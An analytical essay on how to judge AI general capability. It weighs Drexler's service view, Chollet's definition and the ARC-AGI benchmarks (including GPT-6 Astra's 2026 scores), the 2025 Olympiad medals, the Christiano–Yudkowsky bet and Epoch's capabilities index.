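The engineer Eric Drexler proposed Comprehensive AI Services, a picture of many specialised systems doing the world's work. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) defines a service as a task, such as translation, theorem proving or aircraft design, that a system performs for a person or another program. Large services use smaller ones. When somebody needs a new service, existing services help to design, build and test a system that provides it. On this view, general intelligence is the open-ended capacity of the services together to develop new ones, and no single system has to have it.

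Drexler distinguishes learning from competence. People call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. Learning and competence are closely linked in people, but AI developers routinely separate them. A training algorithm does the learning, and the system they release need not keep learning. Drexler writes that even an ideal general learning algorithm would "enable but not entail" any particular competence, because time, information and resources are limited.

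On this account, a success mainly shows what a development process can produce with a certain amount of data and effort. It is a reason to expect the same process to produce other skills from similar inputs, but not to think that the finished system already has them. AlphaZero fits this description because it uses a separate network for each game. Games that a player must learn during the test fit less neatly. Drexler treats the ability to learn as one more capability, so success at these games would be evidence of an unusually useful capability.

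Hanson reviewed the report in *How Lumpy AI Services?* and saw it as similar to his own argument, except that it was about the size of tasks rather than the size of innovations. He also quoted several critics, including the AI researcher Rohin Shah, who thought deep learning had shown that training one system on a whole task works better than a structured approach. Shah expected services to arrive first and a unified agent to outperform them at most tasks later. Another critic argued that if many services need similar faculties, merging the services would be more efficient. Hanson answered that the best machine learning systems already had a lot of structure and that much broader ones would need more.

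A merged system is more efficient only if the faculties are similar, which is the point in dispute between S and D. Language models have since given the critics some support, as Drexler acknowledged in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*. He had envisioned specialised systems, but a single language model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He added that developers still adapt these models to particular jobs with further training and instructions, which improves performance and reliability and lowers costs.

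### Training environments built skill by skill

That further training now supports an industry whose main product is the training environment, a simulated setting for reinforcement learning that determines which actions a model can take and what their effects are. For example, the model might receive a copy of Excel and a request for a table of revenue by region. A grader compares each result with a reference solution, and the score serves as the reward.

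Around the start of 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI laboratories for the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. The first environments covered mathematics and programming, but office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records, had become a major area of growth. Interviewees mostly put the price of a single task at $200 to $2,000, and one mentioned about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a product like Slack, the workplace messaging program. Laboratories such as xAI and Anthropic were also advertising for staff to build environments in-house. In September 2025, the news site The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year.

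If one ability carried over everywhere, it would be odd for laboratories to spend money building particular skills into models. People do not have to practise in advance with every piece of software they might use. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, building in skills beforehand is pointless, and if they will not, AGI is not imminent. By AGI he means, roughly, a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

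Patel also describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks the reply missed that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a training process for each small part of their job. One defence of the laboratories is that they need this kind of training to create an automated AI researcher, which will then solve the problem of learning. Patel finds this implausible and points out that such a researcher would not need to be good at making PowerPoint slides.

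Patel's argument shows that the laboratories do not expect their models to pick up every skill unaided, but not that the models lack a shared ability, since capable learners also benefit from practice. He accepts that it makes sense to teach a model common tools once instead of having every copy learn them separately. The sums are also modest compared with the cost of computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026.

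How this training works is another reason for caution. If a model fails every attempt at a task, training has no successful attempt to reinforce. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted tasks that a model already solves at least 2% or 3% of the time. Training in an environment can greatly strengthen an ability, but the first successes have to come from something other than that training.

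Some builders of reinforcement learning environments even expect training in them to produce an ability shared across domains. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that training across thousands of diverse environments will produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. They write for Mechanize, a company that builds environments and so profits if laboratories want more of them. They think current reinforcement learning on narrow tasks produces abilities that generalise poorly and quickly break down in new contexts. They estimate that the training they have in mind would take around 10,000 years' worth of continuous human work, compared with six years for the approximately 600,000 mathematics problems used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

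Both the diagnosis and the remedy suit a company that sells environments, so neither deserves much weight on the company's word alone. Still, the prediction shows a weakness in the argument from spending, since a laboratory might buy thousands of environments either to create the shared ability, if it believed in S, or to cover each skill, if it believed in D. What laboratories buy is therefore more informative than how much they spend. Purchases of environments that copy particular commercial products suggest that buyers want skill with those products. But one researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should resemble one another and "leverage common skills", which is closer to the toolbox view than to either extreme.

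### One model for many tasks

The hardest fact for the domain-by-domain model to explain is that one language model now does many tasks that used to require separate systems. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* illustrates why this matters with invented costs. Suppose that automating any task from scratch costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion to build and $1 billion to adapt to each task. Automating 100 tasks then costs $100 trillion from scratch, or about $1.1 trillion with the general model. The essay concludes that AI's economic effect would come largely in one big lump, the opposite of what Hanson predicted. But it grants that how suddenly this would happen is debatable, because models became more general gradually from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

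A defender of D can give the same answer as for GPT-3, that broad skills may come from broad training data. Mechanize has made a related argument in another essay, that AlphaGo Zero was trained with more computing power than GPT-3 yet could only play Go, and that the main difference between them was the training data. A model that has read millions of pages of law, medicine and programming may have learned each subject separately within the same network. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* lists data coverage, meaning data for knowledge and skills that the existing dataset lacks, as a separate bottleneck from data quantity and quality. If coverage explains the breadth of language models, both hypotheses predicted that breadth, so it is little evidence for one over the other.

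A model may need little extra training to adapt to a subject because its original training text already covered that subject, and the extra training only brings out what the model had learned. This would weaken the argument that such easy adaptation favours S because wholly separate skills should each need a lot of training.

The pattern of gains from reinforcement learning is mixed. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) reports that when OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn GPT-4o into o1, the model improved most in domains with checkable answers, as D predicts. It also reports that o3, a later model, could work out where a photograph was taken by zooming in and reasoning about the details, although OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do this. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), describes how models that practise on problems with checkable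 answers can spontaneously learn wider skills, such as breaking a problem into intermediate steps and going back and forth between approaches.

Those strategies could help with almost any problem, but working out where a photograph was taken also takes knowledge of road signs, buildings and plants, which a model could have gained from captioned pictures. The toolbox version of D treats the strategies as shared tools and the knowledge as specific to the domain. On this view, o3's success is a reason to expect similar results only where a model already has the relevant knowledge.

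## The view that learning something new is the evidence that counts

An observer can learn little from a model's high score on a task without knowing how the model was prepared for it. This is true whether the model's skills come from one shared ability or from many separate ones. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet builds on this point to define a system as intelligent to the extent that it efficiently acquires skill at tasks it did not know about in advance. Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, and he designs its ARC-AGI benchmarks to apply this definition. Under that definition, the importance of Astra's scores depends on how much Astra learned about the games while playing them.

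### Skill and the preparation behind it

Chollet argues that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. The skill may be useful, but the score no longer shows how well the system would cope with anything else. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports an example from Chollet's own benchmark, ARC. Engineers at the company trained a very small network only on ARC puzzles, and it solved about 76% of a public set from ARC-AGI-1, the oldest version. It solved about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format but harder rules.

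People tend to overlook preparation because a person who plays chess well must have learned the game, using an ability that could have been used for many other things. Deep Blue got its skill from its engineers, so its playing well isn't evidence that it has such an ability. Chollet concludes that a task can demonstrate intelligence in a machine only if the task consists of acquiring skills across a broad range of problems.

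He uses the same argument to answer the common complaint that critics deny a task needs intelligence as soon as a machine can do it. In his view, the people who complain are crediting a chess program with the intelligence of the engineers who created it. This is convincing about Deep Blue, but less so about a language model that succeeds at something its developers never worked on, because no engineer solved that problem for it.

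### Chollet's formal measure

In simplified form, the measure is

**intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]**

Skill is the level of performance the system reaches, and value is how much the assessor cares about the task. The other three quantities describe where the solution comes from. Chollet defines them with algorithmic information theory, in which the information in a program is the length of the shortest code that produces it.

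For each task, he defines the solution as the shortest program that performs well enough. Priors are the share of this solution that the system contains before practice. Experience is the share that practice supplies, counting only information that is relevant and new to the system. Generalization difficulty is the share that would still be missing even with both the initial system and the shortest program that handles the practice situations perfectly. The full formula also averages over the different courses of practice that could bring the system to the required skill.

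Suppose two systems reach the same skill at the same task, with these invented figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Priors | 10% | 60% |
| Experience | 20% | 30% |
| Generalization difficulty | 70% | 10% |
| Difficulty / (priors + experience) | 2.33 | 0.11 |

System A scores 21 times as high as System B because it went far beyond what it had at the start and what it gained from practice. On a test that measured only final skill, the two systems would score the same.

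Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real model, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. The formula is a guide to building tests, and its result depends on which tasks an assessor includes. Chollet offers it as a useful definition without claiming it is the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a philosophical dialogue about his paper, accepts that efficient skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that.

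*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical objection that a benchmark built on the definition may only measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. The later versions of ARC-AGI offer some evidence on this, because they use different puzzles with the same definition.

### What happened after o3's first score

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the rules draw only on ideas that Chollet thinks people have from birth, such as objects, small numbers, simple geometry and agents with goals. Language models' scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024.

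In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3," Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). In his view, earlier language models stored many small programs and could retrieve one that fitted a prompt, but could not combine several into a new one. He believed o3 could combine them, probably by searching through many possible chains of reasoning.

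He also gave reasons for caution. The preview failed some puzzles that people find easy, and OpenAI had trained it on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles. The preview's higher score cost about $4,560 a puzzle, while a person would solve one for about $5. He predicted that the preview might score below 30% on the forthcoming ARC-AGI-2.

The drop turned out to be much larger. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, which differed from the preview, scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2 that May. By July 2026, however, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The newsletter writer Alberto reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had also scored over 90%.

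These later results support the December 2024 expectation that reasoning models would improve rapidly at such puzzles, since the best scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose to about 90% within 14 months of o3's 3%. But they contradict the conclusion that o3 itself could handle most new puzzles that people find easy. However, differences between the preview and the released model may account for some of the drop, and ARC Prize suspects that training on large numbers of similar puzzles contributed to the later rise.

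ARC Prize's leaderboard lists humans at 100% on ARC-AGI-2. The LessWrong post *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed updated* explains that this means at least two of the nine or ten people who tried each puzzle solved at least part of it. The post estimates that the average tester solved 53% or fewer of the puzzles in the set that ARC Prize uses to rank models. If that estimate is right, o3 was still far below ordinary people in May 2025, but models passed them well before reaching 90%.

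### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. On each turn it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell, depending on the game. It is told which actions are available and that it should try to win, but not what the keys do, which object it controls or what winning requires. The first level is easy, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

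The designers avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make each game unlike existing video games and the others in the set. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a practical check for whether two games were probably too similar, which was whether one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize made the rest harder and deliberately different, and it tests commercial models on 55 of them, called the semi-private set.

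Apart from a cap on very fast play, the score for a completed level is

**(human actions / model's actions)²**

If the human baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 earns 25%, and one that takes 100 earns 1%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking longer between moves does not lower the score. Later levels carry more weight, so a model that completes only the first four levels of a five-level game can score at most 66.7% for that game.

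Very different performances can therefore get similar scores. In a five-level game, a model that completes every level but takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. A model that matches the human on the first two levels and then gets stuck scores 20%, although it has not learned most of the game.

The human baseline has changed since launch. It was originally the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March. In April, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* replaced this with the median player on each level, because one lucky run could distort the old baseline. The launch paper's revision of 20 April and the September analysis of Astra both use the median, so the sources appear to conflict only because the rules changed. When an even number of people complete a level, ARC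 Prize's current rules use the slower of the two middle players.

ARC Prize said that the new baseline and a slightly higher cap on level scores together raised results by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. The effect could be larger for a strong model. If the second-best player needed 10 actions and the median player 15, a model that took 15 would have earned 44% under the old rule and would now earn 100%.

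The median also leaves out everyone who failed to complete the level. In ARC Prize's records for the public games, players solved the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). Only two of the 14 people who tried the game bp35 finished it, so the slower of those two sets the baseline for its last level. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each one. Matching the baseline is therefore a higher standard than matching the average person who tried a game.

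### Astra's scores under two harnesses

A harness is the software around a model in a test. It controls what the model can see, remember and use. Under ARC Prize's Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games in September 2026. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% in July. With a different harness, the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 99.9%.

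The harnesses differ in what they carry over from one turn to the next. The Standard harness keeps the notes a model writes but not its private reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July that this put its models at a disadvantage. Sol had its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

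OpenAI tested Sol with its reasoning preserved and with compaction, which summarises a long conversation instead of deleting the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the comparison is unreliable because Opus 5's score came from the harder semi-private games.

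In a reply that The Decoder quotes, Chollet ruled out harnesses designed for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report them along with the cost. The Provider Adapter applies this principle by preserving Astra's private reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize tested Astra under both harnesses with different amounts of reasoning.

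| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline figure of 99.9% is the best of six results, but the worst is 96.7%, so reporting the best makes little difference. When Astra could keep its reasoning, the amount of effort it used hardly mattered. When it could keep only its notes, it generally did better with more effort, although it did worse with low effort than with none. This suggests that Astra lost points under the Standard harness mostly because it failed to preserve what it had worked out, since it could evidently work out nearly all of the games.

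ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI defends its own settings because it trains its models with them and customers use them in its products. Both arguments are reasonable, but they suit different comparisons. The 62.7% is the fairer figure to compare with Sol's 7.8%. The 99.9% is more appropriate for a comparison with people, because human players also remembered their earlier thinking from one move to the next.

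### Fewer actions than people

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that even an AI able to solve a game would need much more exploration than a person. It now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a leading model that has learned how a game works usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

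Astra's notes are further evidence that it worked out rules. It invented a shorthand for each game and used it to record details such as the lengths of moving parts, the positions of the controls and the order in which to use them. A system that won by blind trial and error would have had no use for such notes and would have needed far more moves.

But using few actions doesn't necessarily make a player highly intelligent by Chollet's formula, which counts priors as well as experience. The number of actions measures only the experience gained during a game. The designers tried to keep priors equal by using only ideas that people have from birth. If Astra's training included many similar games, however, it started with part of the solution and deserves less credit for finding the rest.

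The action count also doesn't include computing costs. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted. Chollet's 2019 paper treated computational and energy efficiency as separate from his definition, so an expensive success can still count as efficient learning under it.

momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, objects that the scoring punishes any performance below human level and hides any performance above it, which makes it close to a pass-or-fail test. The published action counts largely answer the complaint about hidden superhuman play. The complaint about low scores is stronger. A model that completes every level with four times the human number of actions scores about 6%. If its successor needs half as many, the score jumps to 25%, and another halving takes it to 100%. Steady improvement can therefore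 look like a sudden breakthrough. This cannot explain the whole rise from below 1% in March, because at least some of the early models could barely play. OpenAI said as much of GPT-5.5, which scored 0.4%.

Those early failures may also have had less to do with learning than they seemed to. People see a coloured picture, while the models receive each frame as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), published in November, argues that results on ARC-AGI-3 depend more on perception than on planning. If so, some of the improvement since March came from models reading grids better. The paper also distinguishes commercial models' results from those in ARC Prize's competition. Commercial models play the public games with no limit on computing, while competition entrants play hidden games offline, with one graphics processor and nine hours. A low score in the competition is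 therefore weak evidence about models like Astra.

### The limits of the games and the moving gap

ARC Prize itself cautions that the result comes from games with closed goals and deterministic rules. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, nothing changes while the player thinks, and completing a level is a clear sign of success. The designers also made every game short enough for a person to solve in about 20 minutes. Someone learning a job has to deal for months with ambiguous feedback and other people's changing wishes. Astra's scores are therefore better evidence about tasks where a few experiments reveal stable rules, such as learning to use unfamiliar software, than about running a project.

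They also do not test OpenAI's own standard for AGI, which refers to economically valuable work. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) noted in late October that OpenAI had promoted the 99.9% score but reported no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks.

Another objection is that ARC Prize redefines the gap between people and machines whenever a model closes it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says that every version aims to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", and the launch paper for ARC-AGI-3 calls the gap "definitionally a moving target". Designers who look for tasks that current models fail will usually find some. A low score at launch is therefore likely whether machines are close to human generality or far from it, which makes it weak evidence either way.

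Chollet had already replied in December 2024, before either of the later versions came out. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By this criterion, looking for new tasks of this kind is itself the test, and finding one shows that a gap remains. The reply is sound as long as successes count as well as failures. ARC Prize seems to count them, since it calls Astra a step change in capability.

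How hard it is to find new tasks, and how long they last, can show whether the gap is large or small. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, from 2019 until o3's preview. ARC-AGI-2 lasted at most 16 months before models reached 90%, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted about six months before Astra. Three intervals make a weak trend, especially as the versions differ in difficulty and developers knew the series better each time. Still, they are hard to reconcile with a large and stable gap on puzzles of this kind. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems' ability to improve themselves, which most people would also find hard. If ARC Prize can no longer find tasks that are easy for people but defeat the best models, Chollet's criterion will be nearly met.

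## The view that only departures from the trend count

Anyone who expected AI models to keep improving quickly also expected them to solve harder tasks, including some of unfamiliar kinds, even if nobody could name the tasks in advance. On this view, a striking result is informative only to the extent that it differs from the forecast. If Astra is about as capable as the trend implied, a forecaster learns little from its success in the games, even if it astonishes people who had made no forecast.

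The view also suggests estimating a new model's general capability from the trend across many tests, and revising that estimate only if the model's results as a whole are well above or below the trend. One medal or one set of games would then change the estimate little.

### The gold medals of July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students. Contestants have four and a half hours on each of two days to solve three problems, and graders mark each written proof out of seven. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, scoring 35 of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal. OpenAI said its model had used no tools and its method was general-purpose rather than specific to the task.

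If OpenAI's claim is right, the medal is more relevant to general capability than the previous AI record was. Google's AlphaProof set that record in 2024, when it solved four Olympiad problems with the help of a separate geometry program. AlphaProof only does mathematics, and it writes its proofs in Lean, a formal language that software can check.

### Burnham's predictions and his verdict

A few weeks before the 2025 contest, Greg Burnham set out in an essay for Epoch AI what he would conclude from various outcomes.

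| Outcome | Burnham's interpretation in advance | His probability |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof wins gold | Perhaps nothing new, if brute force was enough | 70% |
| AlphaProof shows creativity | New ground | 5% |
| A language model solves three problems | Continued gradual progress at proofs | 60% |
| A language model solves the third or sixth problem, or finds a creative solution | At least a leap in proof-writing, and much more if the solution is creative | 5% |

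The third and sixth problems are usually the hardest of their day. Burnham gave medals little weight, because the score needed for gold depends on how well the human contestants do, and people and machines find different problems hard. In 2024 AlphaProof solved the sixth problem, which almost no contestant managed, through a long, tedious case analysis. None of the seven solutions in the organisers' guide for graders looked like AlphaProof's. Burnham doubted that this kind of grinding would get far with most interesting mathematics. He hoped for creative solutions, because they would suggest that AI systems can generalise beyond their training and might make discoveries in other fields.

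*We didn't learn much from the IMO* (Burnham, Epoch AI, August 2025) argues that the gold medals revealed little about progress. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, publishes difficulty ratings for Olympiad problems. He rated the five solved problems between 5 and 25, and the sixth 50, which he calls "brutal". Google had already announced in May that Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think had solved a US national olympiad problem rated 30. When the testing project MathArena gave the 2025 problems to models released before the contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the one rated 25, the hardest of the five. It had four tries, and in each it picked the best of 32 solutions it had written.

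The experimental models might therefore have been slightly better than their predecessors or far better. A problem rated 35 or 40 could have shown which, but the contest had none. Their failure on the sixth problem ruled out only extremely rapid progress.

Burnham saw no sign of a new ability in the proofs. On the third problem, the models substituted prime numbers into the given condition to see what followed, as people do. On the first problem, the easiest for people, Chen's solution reduces a triangle of points to a smaller one in a single sentence. The models used paragraphs of algebra for that step, probably because they lack spatial intuition.

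Burnham did see an advance in reliability. Each company's model had a single submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap, even though no software can check a proof written in ordinary language. Many professions also have standards that experts recognise but cannot easily turn into an automatic test, so this gain in reliability may matter more for general capability than solving one harder problem would have. A forecaster who looks only at the hardest problem solved would miss it. However, people in most professions agree less firmly than mathematicians do on what counts as correct.

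### The value of a written forecast

Solving five of the six problems requires solving the third or the sixth, so Burnham had in effect given a language model at most a 5% chance of solving five. The result was a large surprise relative to his forecast. He had also written that solving the third problem would be at least a leap in proof-writing, but afterwards he called the result incremental.

Burnham's change of mind is defensible. He had judged a problem's difficulty by its position, and in 2025 the third problem was unusually easy for its position. Only one of the previous 25 contests had five or more problems rated 25 or below. Much of the surprise therefore came from the problems rather than the models. He had also warned beforehand that a medal would mean little until someone looked at the problems and solutions.

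Still, Burnham found this particular reason only after the contest, as readers can see from the interpretation he had published earlier. People who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it. The trend view is more vulnerable to this error than the other views because it rests entirely on a claim about what somebody expected. A better commitment would have referred to Chen's ratings, since Chen had no stake in Burnham's forecast.

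### The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects progress to be fairly continuous in fields where many people compete, with heavy investment in AI well before it transforms the economy. Yudkowsky expects more sudden gains. In a published transcript of a discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Rob Bensinger questioned the premise that innovations almost always have a low impact. He argued that whether some undiscovered algorithm could do human-level science cheaply is just a fact about the world, so he did not see how the premise was relevant. A defender of smooth progress can reply that a long record of small innovations is a reason to expect the next one to be small, but the record cannot rule out an exception.

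Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding a prediction on which they clearly disagreed. Yudkowsky suggested, for example, that Christiano should think it more likely than Yudkowsky did that the world economy would double within four years at some point before AI ended the world. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and Christiano (2022) recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The bet was on whether an AI built before the contest would win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits and other conditions of a proposed AI test called the IMO Grand Challenge. Christiano gave this a probability of 8%. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, which Christiano treated as exactly 16%. They staked only their credibility as forecasters.

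The deadline caused some confusion. Christiano explained on the page of a related prediction market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that both men had at first spoken of the end of 2025, but that he had used the Grand Challenge's definition when they needed precise terms for the bet. After the July 2025 announcements, a commenter on his post thought the result did not yet meet the bet's standards but came close to a win for Yudkowsky. Another later reported that the market had resolved to yes and that Christiano had confirmed it.

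For an observer choosing between the two forecasters, the likelihood ratio is

**P(gold | Yudkowsky) / P(gold | Christiano) = 0.16 / 0.08 = 2**

An observer who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally should now give Yudkowsky's view a 67% probability. Without a gold medal, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.84 / 0.92, or about 0.91, and the probability of Yudkowsky's view would have dropped to 48%. Christiano expressed the same amounts as one bit of credit for Yudkowsky if Yudkowsky won, and an eighth of a bit for himself if Christiano won.

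One commenter thought a factor of 2 was far too strong because neither man had studied the question much. The commenter proposed about 1.05, which would move an undecided observer only from 50% to 51%. Christiano largely agreed. Each man had spent a few hours thinking about the numbers, and Christiano said it would be reasonable not to update much.

Another reason to prefer a small factor is that a believer in smooth progress could easily have given a higher probability than Yudkowsky did. One commenter took Yudkowsky's side for different reasons, and another put the chance at 30%. Someone who gave 30% and expected smooth progress would have beaten Yudkowsky by a factor of almost 2. The outcome favours people who thought Olympiad mathematics would be fairly easy for AI, whatever they believed about sudden progress.

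Christiano made a similar point before the outcome was known. He wrote that the bet was a weak test of extrapolating trends, because there was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and of continuity in crowded fields, because few people had invested in automated theorem proving. He still committed to raising his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, if there was a gold medal. These changes correspond to likelihood ratios of 2 and about 2.3. By the conservation rule, four contests without a gold medal should have lowered the 25% only to about 24%.

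Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the four contests. He counted the sixth problem as the hardest, unless it was algebra and the third was combinatorics, in which case he counted the third. That exception applied in 2024, when AlphaProof solved the sixth problem but not the third, so it did not meet the condition. No AI system solved the sixth problem in 2025. Yudkowsky had not given a probability for this part, so nobody can calculate a ratio for it.

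The date of a forecast also matters. In early 2022, Christiano thought a gold medal was unlikely. By August 2024, after AlphaProof had solved four problems, a gold medal would have surprised far fewer people.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The trend view needs a measure that covers many abilities. The usual choice is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time. A plain average would not work, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them. Epoch instead uses a method from the statistics of examinations. In its closely related index for mathematics, the probability that a model solves a problem is

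**P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))**

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the problem's difficulty, and a is how sharply the problem separates strong models from weak ones. σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Epoch estimates the abilities and difficulties together, so two models' scores can be compared even if the models took different tests.

The ECI has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. The frontier is the highest score any model has reached by a given date. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Its later analysis, with data from 1 September 2026, found a rise of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

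OpenAI began to release Astra two days after the date of those data, so the later analysis provides a real forecast. It predicted a score of 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8. Epoch gave Astra 167, which is 1.7 points above the trend line, well within the interval, and about six weeks ahead of schedule. The frontier rose by 17 points in the almost 13 months from GPT-5 to Astra, or about 16 points a year. By this measure, Astra was a good model that arrived roughly on trend.

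### Leaps that an average can hide

A combined score can stay on its trend while one ability improves sharply. If an index were a plain average of 40 benchmarks, a gain of 60 percentage points on one would raise the average by only 1.5 points. The ECI is more complicated, but it also dilutes a gain on a single test. Astra's ECI score was about 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol's, while its ARC-AGI-3 score under the Standard harness was 55 percentage points higher. If ARC-AGI-3 measures the ability to learn something new, a forecaster who watched only the ECI would have missed the most interesting change.

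Defenders of the trend view can answer that, instead of following one number, they can forecast each benchmark separately and count a leap on any of them as a departure. This is a good reply, but it brings back the problem of selection. With a 90% interval for each of 40 benchmarks, about four results should fall outside their intervals by chance. A forecaster therefore needs to name the important benchmarks beforehand or require much larger departures.

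### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Composite indices can disagree about the same model. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reported that Astra performed about as well as Sol on the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. On 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra 6 points ahead of Sol on that index. A new version of the index, introduced two days earlier, may explain the difference. An observer could have called Astra a disappointment or a clear advance, depending on which result they read.

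Epoch has also changed its method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents a version with better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Tim H (2026) soon objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Under the formula for P(correct), with a set to 1, a score of 99% puts a model's ability 4.6 units above the difficulty of the test, and 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above, but no finite ability gives 100%. Statisticians therefore have to treat a perfect score as slightly lower, and the value they choose matters most for the strongest models, whose distance from the trend is in question.

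Defenders can reply that all measurement involves such choices, and that an index fixed before a model's release is still a fair test of a forecast. Astra matched the forecast on the version of the ECI then in use, but this shows only that it was on trend by that index.

### When the trend itself steepens

The trend itself can also change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures, progress had sped up. Two straight lines described this best, one for earlier models and one for reasoning models, with a jump between them. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the future rate is uncertain.

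OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, departed from the trend for non-reasoning models. That trend line gives 134.3 for mid-December 2024, with an upper limit of about 139, and the full version of o1 scored 142.7. If the same line had continued to September 2026, it would have reached about 145, which is 22 points below Astra, even though Astra is on trend for a line fitted in 2026.

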